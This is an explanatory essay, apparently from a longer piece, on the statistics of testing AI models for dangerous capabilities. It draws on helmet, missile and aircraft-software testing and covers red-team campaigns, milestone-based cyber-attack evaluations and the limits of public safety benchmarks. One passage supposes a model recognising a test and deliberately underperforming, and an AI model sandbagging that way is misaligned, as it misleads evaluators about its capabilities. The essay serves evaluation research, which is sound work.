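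The problem was the 10% figure. Data given to the National Research Council showed 7 penetrations in 12,147 shots, or about 0.06%, and the council cautiously assumed a rate of 0.5%. Helmets with ten times that rate, 5%, would pass DOT&E's new test 94% of the time, whereas the old test would fail them almost two times in three. A manufacturer who knew this could save money on materials with little fear of failing, so the council worried that the new test would allow quality to decline. The council found no scientific basis for the 10% figure, which DOT&E had apparently carried over from body armor, and recommended a test that new helmets would pass only if they were at least as good as current ones.

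Slaughter was therefore right to be worried, but the number 17 was not the underlying problem. The Army first responded by requiring no penetrations in the first 22 of the 240 shots. This lowers the chance of passing a helmet with a 5% penetration rate to about 31%, but it still fails a helmet with a 0.5% rate about one time in ten. The 3-in-240 rule does better on both counts. Although it allows three penetrations, it is far stricter than a short test that allows none. Hester, Johnson and Freeman (2015) describe the rule in *Managing Risks*. They helped develop it at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that supports DOT&E.

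The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Advanced Combat Helmet Technical Assessment* (2013) pointed out another weakness in the 17-in-240 test. A design could pass even if all 17 penetrations occurred in the 60 shots at room temperature, a rate of 28%. The later rule allows no more than two penetrations in any one helmet size, with similar limits for each environment and each place on the helmet.

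The National Research Council also advised reporting an upper confidence bound after each test, because a "pass" alone discards information. Under the 2010 rule, a helmet would have passed with either one or ten penetrations in 240 shots, but the 90% upper bound on its penetration probability is 1.6% with one and about 6% with ten.

AI developers could make the same mistake with safeguards. Safeguards that fail against 5% of attacks would have a 36% chance of meeting a standard of "no successful attacks in 20 attempts" but would almost never meet "at most 3 in 240", even though the first standard sounds stricter. Counting failures this way makes sense only when the question is how often something happens, not whether it can happen at all.

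### How far a clean record should change someone's mind

A confidence bound shows which rates the data rule out. It doesn't show how strongly a clean record favors a safe model over a dangerous one, because a fairly safe model might also have been unlikely to produce that record. For red-teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) addresses this with a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the result if the model is risky divided by its probability if the model is acceptable.

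Suppose a risky model gives harmful answers to 1% of test prompts and an acceptable one to 0.5%. The chance of n clean answers is 0.99ⁿ for the risky model and 0.995ⁿ for the acceptable one, so the likelihood ratio is (0.99/0.995)ⁿ. For 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, the ratio is 0.073. Someone who initially thought a model equally likely to be risky or acceptable should, after 520 clean answers, consider it about 14 times as likely to be acceptable as risky.

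If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05% instead, the ratio for the same 520 clean answers is 0.77. An evaluator who started with a 50% probability that the model was the risky one should lower it only to 44%, because either model would probably have passed.

The number of clean trials needed to shift the odds by a factor of k is approximately ln k / (p(1 − r)), where p is the risky model's rate and r is the acceptable model's rate as a fraction of it. Kaur mostly uses r = 0.5, and the exact formula gives these figures:

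| Risky model's rate | Clean trials to rule it out at 95% confidence | To shift the odds 10 times | To shift the odds 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

A run of 299 clean trials rules out a 1% rate at 95% confidence, but it favors a 0.5% rate over a 1% rate by a factor of only 4.5. A model with an acceptable rate of 0.5% would have only a 22% chance of producing such a record.

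How far the evidence must shift the odds depends on the stakes and on what the evaluator believed beforehand. If releasing a risky model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the odds start out even, she should release the model only after evidence shifts the odds toward "acceptable" by a factor of at least 100. If other evidence had already made the model ten times as likely to be acceptable as risky, a factor of 10 would be enough.

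Solving the formula for the risky rate gives what Kaur treats as the limit of feasible testing. If developers can run at most N trials, a clean record can shift the odds by a factor of k only when the risky rate is above roughly ln k / (N(1 − r)). With 100,000 trials, halving the odds requires a rate above about 1 in 72,000, and a tenfold shift requires one above about 1 in 22,000. For harms rarer than that, Kaur argues that developers should stop building larger test sets and rely on other kinds of evidence.

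That advice is sound for a fixed list of prompts, but the rate depends on how hard the testers try and what they count as harm, as well as on the model. A grader who also counts partly harmful answers will record more events, perhaps enough to study a harm that is otherwise too rare. This helps only if the partly harmful answers are related to the severe harm, just as a helmet tester can learn from the depth of a dent only if it is related to brain injury.

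### When zero is stronger evidence than one

Kaur also compares a clean record with a single harmful answer, and concludes that the clean record is the stronger evidence above a certain rate. With r = 0.5, that rate is about ln 2 / n, or 0.13% for 520 prompts. The table shows how far each result shifts the odds.

| Risky model's rate (the acceptable model's is half) | No harmful answers in 520 | One harmful answer in 520 |
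|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 times toward acceptable | 6.8 times toward acceptable |
| 0.2% | 1.7 times toward acceptable | 1.2 times toward risky |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times toward acceptable | 1.5 times toward risky |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times toward acceptable | 1.9 times toward risky |

The top row is surprising because one harmful answer in 520 favors the acceptable model. A model with a 1% rate should give about five harmful answers, and one with a 0.5% rate should give two or three, so a single harmful answer is fewer than expected from either. Kaur highlights this row as a case in which a clean record carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful answer, on a logarithmic scale. That is correct, but both results favor the acceptable model, so the clean record isn't outweighing evidence against it.

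A clean record is stronger evidence for the model than one harmful answer is against it only when the true rate of harmful answers is between the crossing point and twice the crossing point, or about 0.13% to 0.27% for 520 prompts. Below this range, one harmful answer is the stronger evidence, and above it, one harmful answer counts in the model's favor. Nobody running such a test knows the true rate well enough to be sure it falls in so narrow a range.

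The comparison also assumes that the evaluator is choosing between two rates and that both kinds of model sometimes give harmful answers. If she wants to know whether a model can produce a working exploit, a reproducible success is nearly conclusive. Kaur measures the strength of this evidence as 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure reports a false success. If that chance is 1%, one reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 100, and it remains strong evidence however many failures came before it.

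### Would the test have caught a capable model?

A test that never detects a capability gives every model a clean record. To judge whether a clean record is evidence that a model lacks the capability, an evaluator needs to know how often the same test detects the capability in a model that has it (q₁) and how often it falsely detects it in a model that doesn't (q₀). If n independent trials all fail to detect the capability, the likelihood ratio for having it versus lacking it is [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ.

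In Kaur's invented examples, each trial is a whole campaign by skilled attackers. If a campaign gets harmful output from 90% of risky models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign multiplies the odds that a model is acceptable by 0.9/0.1 = 9. With a fixed set of prompts that gets harmful output 0.1% of the time from risky models and 0.05% of the time from acceptable ones, it would take about 4,400 clean answers to provide the same evidence.

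Now suppose the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, because the attackers are very good or the grader is lenient. One failure then shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, and five failures by 7.6, which is still less than the single failure above. If the campaign succeeds against 90% of both risky and acceptable models, a failure is no evidence either way. Interpreting a red team's failures therefore requires its success rate against acceptable models as well as risky ones.

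For capability tests, q₀ should be close to zero, because a model that can't build an exploit should fail a test that requires one. It rises if the answer has leaked into the training data, if the grader makes mistakes, or if a human helper does the hard part. When q₀ is near zero, the value of a clean record depends almost entirely on q₁. One failed attempt shifts the odds by a factor of 10 if the test detects 90% of capable models, but by a factor of only 1.1 if it detects 10%.

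To measure q₁, the evaluator has to run the same test on a *positive control*, a model known to have the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the test catches them. The control also needs enough runs. If the test catches it in 9 campaigns out of 10, the 95% lower bound on q₁ is only 61%. At 61%, one failed campaign against the new model shifts the odds by a factor of about 2.5, compared with 10 at the observed rate of 90%.

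A suitable control may not exist for a capability that no model has yet shown. An evaluator could instead use human experts or a model given part of the solution, but a test that detects the capability in either might still miss a model that solves the problem differently. The control also overstates q₁ if the new model recognizes the test and deliberately does badly.

Evaluators also have to count a campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, because the expert adjusts each prompt to the last reply. With the 90% and 10% hit rates, counting each prompt as a trial would turn the odds from a single failed campaign from 9 to 1 into 9¹⁰⁰ to 1. For a related reason, the National Research Council preferred to count helmets instead of shots in helmet tests. Five penetrations in one helmet suggest one bad helmet, while one penetration in each of five suggests a bad design.

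### What the public test sets measure

Kaur applies these calculations to eight public test sets. The largest has 2,100 items, so a clean record on it would give a 95% upper bound of 0.14%. The bound for AdvBench's 520 prompts is 0.57%. These sets are large enough to rule out a 1% rate but far too small to rule out 0.01%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would complete AdvBench without a harmful answer 59% of the time.

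The sets are worse at comparing models. To detect a drop from 1% to 0.5% with 80% power, an evaluator would need about 3,680 prompts for each model. Kaur estimates that the eight sets have between 15% and 59% power.

None of this helps much in deciding whether a model can build a weapon. The test sets mostly measure whether a model gives harmful answers on request, which is a matter of its safeguards. One of them, XSTest, contributes 250 harmless prompts and measures how often a model wrongly refuses them. Another, SafetyBench, is a multiple-choice quiz. The positive control is the part of Kaur's argument that matters most for dangerous capability evaluations.

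### From the test to the world

Even a perfect record on a long test describes only the conditions in the test. The Army fired 9-mm pistol bullets at its helmets, but the National Research Council notes that these bullets cause a relatively small share of soldiers' injuries and that explosions cause most. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the 9-mm test was also supposed to represent larger fragments. Using the test this way relies on a *linking assumption*, a claim about how test results relate to results elsewhere. The assumption might be a good one, but 240 more pistol shots wouldn't confirm it. The same helmets don't stop the rifle rounds that were most common in the field.

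Kaur states the problem generally, with Q as the distribution of prompts in the test and P as the distribution in real use. A clean record on prompts drawn from Q limits the average harm rate over Q but not over P, because all the harm could come from a kind of prompt that is almost absent from Q and very common in P. For example, a model might be dangerous only in a language that the testers left out.

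A linking assumption can be a single number. If no kind of prompt is more than K times as common in real use as in the test, the harm rate in real use is at most K times the rate in the test. With K = 10, the 299 clean trials that limit the test rate to 1% limit the real rate to 10%. For a helmet or missile, testers can often estimate how common each condition will be. In 1998, the National Research Council described how they could average a missile's hit rates over scenarios, weighting each scenario by its frequency and military importance.

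An attacker makes K very large. If one technique makes up a thousandth of the test but all of the attacker's attempts, K is 1,000, and 299 clean trials can't rule out a 100% success rate. Lowering the upper limit to 10% would take about 30,000 clean trials of the same mixture, or 29 of the technique itself if the evaluator knew which one to try.

Kaur also compared two popular test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 messages that real people had sent to chatbots. One measure of similarity counted shared words and phrases, and another used a neural network to compare meanings. On both, the test prompts were a little more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages (0.18 against 0.057, and 0.19 against 0.055).

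This gap is real but not very surprising. Prompts on one subject will resemble each other more than general conversation, and test designers want their prompts to look like attacks. The measurement shows that a clean record on these sets is a poor guide to how often ordinary users see harmful answers. As Kaur acknowledges, it doesn't show how much the sets differ from what attackers send, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Kaur considers building such a collection more urgent than adding prompts to the existing tests.

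## What does failure in single attempts say about many attempts?

A clean record limits how often a model succeeds in a single attempt, but many attackers can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in B attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴮ

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 5,000.

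Evaluators can use the same formula to bound an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts. After n straight failures in testing, the 95% upper bound on that chance over B attempts is 1 − 0.05^(B/n). If the attacker makes as many attempts as the evaluator did, the bound is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker has less than a 1% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, the evaluator needs about 29,800 straight failures.

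The formula needs the success rate on a single task, and it gives the wrong answer if that rate is replaced by an average over tasks of different difficulty. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example in which an agent succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. With p = 35%, the formula gives an 88% chance of success within five attempts. The agent would solve only 75% of the tasks in five attempts each, because it would still fail about a third of the hard ones. But an attacker who can choose one of the easy tasks would have a 99.97% chance of success within five attempts.

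### When attackers can keep trying

Repeated attempts are most dangerous when they are cheap and the attacker can tell which one worked. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* that hacking often meets both conditions, since a successful break-in is usually obvious and the profits can pay for a lot of computing. The danger also depends on whether a failed attempt changes the target. An attacker can attack a copy of a program on their own computer as often as they like, but may get only one serious attempt at a login page that locks the account after a few wrong passwords.

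Anthropic's search for unknown software flaws shows how cheap attempts can be. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a thousand runs of the model on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. One run found a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. That run cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the relevant cost is the total, just under $20,000. At under $20 a run, 5,000 attempts would cost less than $100,000. Software can automatically check whether a reported bug of this general type is real. The runs weren't identical trials, though, because the team told each one to concentrate on a different file.

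Laboratory work is much harder to repeat. Each novice in the trial by Hong and colleagues had eight weeks, and nobody can repeat that thousands of times. A novice working alone might also be unable to tell whether an attempt had worked.

The formula can understate the risk if the attacker learns from failures. Wei and colleagues gave a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder, problems from a hacking contest for high school students. When the model rewrote its own instructions after each failure, it solved more problems than with the same number of independent attempts. Less than $36 of computing raised the success rate more than 40% above its baseline of 58%.

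They also trained the model on 33 of its own successful runs. After ten passes through this data, the model did better on its first attempt at the practice problems, but its attempts became less varied, and it did worse when given many attempts. Ranking two agents by their first attempts can therefore put them in the wrong order for how well they do with many.

Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number of attempts until the success rate stops rising, and show that it has. Anthropic used 30 attempts per task for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI used 12 for o3. This advice works well once a model has some successes. If it has none, the success rate is flat at zero from the start, and the evaluator can't tell whether the model would have succeeded on the next attempt or never.

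### Testing a long task one step at a time

Complete attempts at long tasks are often too expensive to run thousands of times. Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed an alternative in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divided a task into *milestones*, which the agent must pass in order, and started separate runs at the beginning of each one, as if the agent had already completed the earlier steps. The estimated chance of completing the task is the product of the success rates at each step:

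P(task) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step k, given step k − 1)

Suppose a task has three steps and the agent passes each 10% of the time, so it completes the task in one of every 1,000 runs on average. If each step is tested 100 times, multiplying the three measured pass rates gives an estimate of the completion rate with a standard error about half the true rate. The same 300 attempts would be enough for about 270 runs from the start of the task, because most runs end at the first step. An estimate from those runs would have a standard error almost twice the true rate, and most of the time it would be zero.

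Phuong and colleagues' scores are out of date because they tested Gemini 1.0 models. More recent models can complete some very long tasks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in April 2026, describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in a later round of tests.

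Small improvements at each step can have a large effect on a task this long. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a 30% chance of completing the task would require a 96.3% success rate per step, and a 60% chance would require 98.4%. Ten attempts per round are too few to show that the underlying rate doubled. Even at the 30% rate, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. But AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a well-defended network, the first failed attempt might alert defenders, who could then block further attempts.

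Testing individual steps can also reveal why an agent fails. Mythos Preview initially failed AISI's other simulation, an attack on an industrial control system, because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers that came first. Its failures were therefore weak evidence of its skill with industrial equipment, and in the later tests it completed this attack in 3 of 10 attempts. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026) describes a similar case, in which Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed bad at reusing what it had gained earlier in an attack, mainly because it rarely got far enough to have anything to reuse.

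### How well do milestone estimates match complete runs?

Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, checked the milestone method on ten tasks that models could sometimes complete. Using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, they ran each task 100 times from start to finish and 100 times at each milestone. When they counted a complete run as a success only if the agent passed every milestone in the prescribed order, the true success rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval for just one task.

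An attacker doesn't care about the prescribed order. When Højmark and colleagues counted any run with a correct final answer, the true rate was above the interval for seven of the ten tasks. These are four of the ten:

| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper end of interval | Correct final answers in complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a program, run it and change it again | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
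| Scavenger hunt through folders | 39% | 48% | 79% |
| Quantities of freon | 56% | 65% | 91% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 25% | 33% | 29% |

Two of the seven misses, on tasks not shown here, are small enough to be chance, since the "true" rates also come from only 100 runs. The other five are harder to dismiss. Agents often reached the answer by a route that the milestones didn't include, although Højmark and colleagues had chosen tasks that seemed to have a fixed order. On the program-editing task in the top row, the only one in the set where success was rare, agents succeeded ten times as often as the method's upper limit. One task isn't much evidence, but dangerous capability evaluators usually want to estimate rare successes.

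For steps that an agent never passed, Phuong and colleagues had an expert choose the most promising of several next actions, ranked by how likely the model was to produce them. They converted these choices into an estimated probability of success, and even choosing the model's top-ranked action multiplied the estimate by one half. The model completed an easy eight-step task 96% of the time, but the estimate for that task was 0.4%, about one half to the eighth power.

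Step-by-step tests can also overstate what an agent can do. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built *CyScenarioBench* in response to models that do well on single tasks but fail to put them in sequence or recover from their own mistakes. A run that starts from an evaluator's solution to the earlier steps doesn't test whether the agent can recover from mistakes it would have made in those steps.

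### What a failed attempt erases

The milestone method estimates the chance of success in one complete run. Estimating it for a campaign of many attempts also requires knowing what the agent loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works this out for a chain of k milestones. Each attempt at a milestone uses one unit of a budget B. A success moves the agent to the next milestone, and a failure sends it back to its last checkpoint.

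In what the paper calls *full reset*, every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, so it needs k successes in a row to complete the task. A streak of k successes can end at B − k + 1 points in the campaign. If every step has success rate p, a streak ending at any given point has probability at most pᵏ, so the agent completes the task with probability at most (B − k + 1)pᵏ, or roughly Bpᵏ.

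If the agent keeps every milestone it has passed (*full retention*), it needs only k successes across its B attempts. There are about Bᵏ/k! ways to choose which k attempts succeed, so the chance of completing the task is roughly (Bp)ᵏ/k!. Both approximations hold only when completing the task is unlikely, and the full-retention one holds only if Bp is also small.

Suppose a task has four milestones, with a 1% success rate at each and a budget of 100 attempts. If every failure erases all progress (full reset), the chance of completing the task is about one in a million. A single checkpoint halfway raises it to about one in 21,000, and keeping every milestone reached (full retention) raises it to 1.8%. Doubling the budget roughly doubles the risk under full reset, but with retention it can multiply a small risk by up to 16.

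The amount of testing required differs just as much. Suppose an evaluator wants to show with 97.5% confidence that an agent with a million attempts per campaign would complete a four-step task in fewer than one in 10,000 campaigns. She needs about 1,200 failures under full reset and about 16 million under full retention.

Checkpoints also affect which steps an evaluator should test. Suppose an agent must pass three steps in a row to reach a checkpoint, then pass one final step, and each step has a 1% success rate. The three-step stretch takes about a million attempts on average, while the final step takes about 100. With 10,000 attempts, the agent will almost certainly pass the final step if it reaches the checkpoint. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, when completing the task is rare, the most efficient test divides its runs equally among the steps in the stretches that still hold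 the agent back and gives almost none to the others.

### Four milestones with ten failures each

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply their method to one of Phuong and colleagues' results. In the "Implement paper" task, two Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. Phuong and colleagues reported a Bayesian upper bound of less than one in 2,700 for one complete run, and gave no bound for repeated attempts.

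If all four steps have the same success rate, the forty failures put the 97.5% upper confidence bound on that rate at 8.81%. The product of the four rates is largest when they are equal, so its upper bound is 0.0881⁴, or about one in 16,600, even if the rates differ.

Suppose the agent's chance of completing the task during a campaign must stay below 1%. Under full reset, the upper limit on that chance, (B − 3) × 0.0881⁴, stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts. This limit slightly overstates the risk because a failed run sometimes uses more than one attempt. A computer-assisted proof extends the budget to 185 attempts. Under full retention, the budget is only 10 attempts. If an agent had an 8.81% success rate at every step and kept its progress, it would complete the task within 185 attempts more than 99.99% of the time.

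These budgets count attempts at single steps. Counted in complete runs from the beginning, the full-reset limit is 166. The next table shows how the budgets change with the record, using the simpler formula for full reset:

| Clean record | Limit on campaign risk | Attempts covered, full reset | Attempts covered, full retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 steps, 5 failures each | 1% | 15 | 6 |
| 4 steps, 10 failures each | 1% | 169 | 10 |
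| 4 steps, 20 failures each | 1% | 2,427 | 19 |
| 4 steps, 40 failures each | 1% | 37,061 | 37 |
| 6 steps, 10 failures each | 1% | 222,455 | 31 |
| 4 steps, 10 failures each | 0.1% | 19 | 6 |

Doubling the number of failures at each step roughly halves the highest plausible success rate. Under full reset, this divides the risk on a four-step task by about 16, so extra tests appear well worth the effort. Under full retention, it only about doubles the number of attempts covered.

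An evaluator who can't show that failures erase progress should probably use the figures that assume progress is retained, because an AI agent's operator can often save its files and conversation and restart from the last good point. A full reset is more plausible when the target forces the agent to start over, for example by closing the agent's way in after an alarm.

### When the bound fails

Both budgets depend on the *transport assumption* that success rates measured from prepared states are at least as high as the agent's rates in real use, whatever has happened earlier in the campaign. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the forty runs don't test this assumption. A prepared state might lack notes that the agent would have made on the way, and those notes could make the next step easier. The assumption also fails if the agent learns from its mistakes, as the one that rewrote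 its own instructions did, so ten fresh runs at a step can't be used to estimate how likely the agent is to pass it after fifty failures.

The model also assumes that an agent can succeed only by completing every listed step. An agent that can skip a milestone or enter a network another way may succeed more often than its success rates at those steps imply. Højmark and colleagues' results suggest that this problem is common, even on tasks that look strictly sequential.

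Attempts can also share a hidden cause, and the paper gives a counterexample with two milestones and full retention. Suppose an attack works only on servers that run an outdated program, and always works on those. If 10% of servers run that program, an evaluator who tries each step on freshly chosen servers will measure a success rate of about 10% for each step. The model then gives a 1% chance of completing the task in two attempts. The real chance is 10%, because an agent that has passed the first step must be attacking a server that runs the outdated program, where the second step always works.

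A cause like this would also invalidate the four-milestone result. If 8.8% of servers were vulnerable at every step, forty tests on forty different servers would all fail about 2.5% of the time, so forty failures couldn't rule this out. An agent attacking a random server would then complete the task in just four attempts 8.8% of the time. If the evaluator had run all forty tests on the same server, they would all fail 91% of the time, and forty failures would provide no more evidence than one.

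Splitting a task into more steps can create the same problem. In the table, going from four steps to six raises the full-reset budget from 169 to 222,455. If the two added steps depend on the same insight as an existing step, the evaluator has collected more failures without finding another real obstacle.

For a task with only one step, a shared cause has the opposite effect. Five thousand attempts on a server that isn't vulnerable are no more likely to succeed than one, so 1 − (1 − p)ᴮ overstates the risk. This is reassuring only if the attacker has to stick to one server.

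### What reliability engineers learned from components

Reliability engineers often test the parts of a system separately because the whole system fails too rarely, or is too expensive to test. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues trace their method back to this work. In 1957, Buehler published confidence limits for the product of two probabilities, which engineers can use for a system that fails only if both of its parts fail. If two backup pumps each fail one time in 100, and their failures are independent, they fail together one time in 10,000. But if floods cause most of the failures, the pumps will probably fail together more often than that, because the same flood can stop both.

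In 2020, Bishop and Povyakalo worked out what failure-free tests of a system's parts can show when the parts may fail together for any reason. If the system fails only when every part fails, the tests of all the parts give no stronger evidence than the same number of tests of the whole system. An attack that succeeds only when the agent passes every step has the same structure, with passed steps corresponding to failed parts.

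With ten failures at each of four milestones, their formula gives an upper limit of 9.2% on the chance that one complete run succeeds. Forty failed runs of the complete task would give almost the same limit. Multiplying the milestone probabilities gives a limit of one in 16,600. The 9.2% limit is about 1,500 times as high, only because multiplying assumes that passing one milestone doesn't make the next one easier than it was in the test.

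Evaluators can check that assumption on similar but easier tasks, where the model sometimes succeeds. They can run both the complete task and its separate steps and compare the results, as Højmark and colleagues did. They can also start some runs from states that the agent reached on its own, on several targets. If the success rate at a later step is much higher in those runs than in runs from the prepared state, the evaluator shouldn't multiply the steps' success rates.

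## How can events too rare to observe be estimated?

Multiplying milestone success rates works only when a task has known steps that an agent must pass in order. A single destructive command or one dangerous sentence in a chat has no such steps, so an evaluator has to estimate its probability some other way. Very small probabilities matter when a model has many users, because a harmful behavior that occurs once in a million requests will occur about a thousand times in a billion.

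### The limit on testing alone

Engineers who build aircraft software have faced this problem for decades. The best-known requirement for civil airliners allows fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even at one failure per billion hours, a system would have about a 10% chance of failing at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

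Butler and Finelli of NASA showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testers can't demonstrate a very low failure rate by running the software and waiting for it to fail. In their example, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission would run for about ten billion hours on average before failing. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for a single failure. With 10,000 copies they would still wait 114 years, and one failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

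Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. Butler and Finelli reanalyzed an experiment in which a program's failure probability fell from 98% per input after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, a flight computer handling ten inputs a second would need 23 fixes to meet the requirement, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues, because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first and the remaining ones are rarer and harder to find. In tests of a command and control system, total testing time had to grow nearly twelvefold for the average time to the next failure to become 3.6 times as long. A developer who patches jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) as testers find them should probably expect a similar slowdown.

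AI evaluators can partly get around this limit by running thousands of copies of a model at once. Their main constraint is cost. By the rule of three, ruling out a rate of one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million runs without the event. At $20 a run, roughly what Anthropic paid when it searched for flaws in OpenBSD, this would cost $60 million, and ruling out a rate of one in a billion would cost $60 billion.

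Testing short answers takes far fewer resources. But Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that easier testing shifts the doubt to whether testers can trust their equipment and their way of judging each result. Suppose an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000. If the true rate of harmful answers is one in a million, three million runs will produce about 3 harmful answers and 300 false alarms.

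Littlewood and Strigini also deny having set a fixed limit on the reliability that testers can demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the budget. Ashmore (2014), of the UK's defense laboratory, similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, but probably not in every case. A model that misbehaved only very rarely could pass a finite test, whatever the budget.

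### What prior evidence can add

Evaluators can combine testing with other evidence, such as how similar systems have performed. In their 1993 paper, Littlewood and Strigini calculate how much this helps. They describe an assessor's prior belief about the failure rate with two numbers, a and b. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of running another t hours without one is

((b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t))ᵃ

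When a = 1, the prior belief has the same effect as b hours of failure-free running. An assessor with no prior evidence (b = 0) who sees 1,000 hours without a failure should therefore give even odds that the system will run another 1,000 hours without failing. To give even odds on a million hours after the same test, she needs a prior equivalent to 999,000 failure-free hours, so nearly all of her confidence comes from what she believed before the test.

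A good track record rarely justifies such a strong prior. If an assessor starts with no opinion of a developer, and the developer's last n products all met the requirement, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 86% after five products. The calculation also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, which is doubtful for a new frontier model.

A complete prior is also hard to defend, because few people can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states only the beliefs she can support and assumes the worst about the rest.

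Suppose an evaluator has good reason to be 90% sure that a model can't perform some harmful action at all. She wants to show that its success rate is no more than one in a million, but she has no idea how to spread the other 10% of her belief over the possible rates. The worst case is a rate just above one in a million, because a higher rate would be easier to detect. After n clean runs, the probability that the model meets her standard is therefore at least

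0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − 10⁻⁶)ⁿ)

A thousand clean runs raise this probability from 90% to only 90.01%. Even with her strong prior, reaching 99% takes 2.4 million clean runs, about half of the 4.6 million that a 99% confidence bound would require.

Another advantage of evidence that a model can't do something at all is that it holds no matter how many people use the model. In their follow-up, Littlewood and Strigini argue that good engineering practice supports this sort of claim, which they call the "probability of perfection", better than it supports any particular failure rate.

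For many current models, though, it isn't plausible to assume that refusals are perfect. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) asked five small open models 313 harmful questions without any jailbreak. When Meta's Llama-3.1-8B always picked its most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers sampled 10,000 random answers to each question, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions. Even for the most cautious model, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%.

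### Importance sampling

Evaluators can also get more information from each run by using *importance sampling*. They test failure-prone cases more often than those cases occur in ordinary use, then count each failure for less to compensate. If case x makes up a share P(x) of ordinary use and a share Q(x) of the test, each failure on x gets a weight of P(x)/Q(x). The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs. This estimate is correct on average as long as the test has some chance of including every case that can fail.

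Suppose a model receives 1,000 equally common kinds of request and fails on only one of them, 1% of the time. Its overall failure rate is one in 100,000, so 10,000 ordinary runs would probably show no failures. A tester who suspects that kind could draw half of her 10,000 runs from it and half from the ordinary mixture. She would see about 50 failures and weight each by about 0.002 to correct for the oversampling. Her estimate would be about one in 100,000, with a standard error of about 14% of that estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about five million runs to produce 50 failures.

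In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) automate the search for failure-prone cases. Five nines means 99.999% accuracy, and estimating such a low failure rate with a 10% relative standard error takes ten million ordinary runs. They made about 100,000 variants of each of nine school math problems by changing names and numbers, and tested three small models on them. The failures were highly concentrated. On one problem about juggling, 82% of the errors by OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when two sevenths of the golf balls were blue.

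The software first draws variants at random. Over ten rounds, it shifts the sampling toward the names and numbers that appear in failures, a procedure called the *cross-entropy method*. It then mixes some uniform sampling back in so that every variant has some chance of appearing.

The largest saving was 156-fold, for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem, when the model's answer was the majority vote of 16 attempts. With four attempts on the same problem, the method saved almost nothing. Voting removes random slips, so the errors that remain are more concentrated. Across the 52 combinations of model, problem and number of votes for which Kim and colleagues report a saving with 10% uniform sampling, the median was a little under threefold. Most of the precise estimates they highlight are for failure rates between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, well short of five nines.

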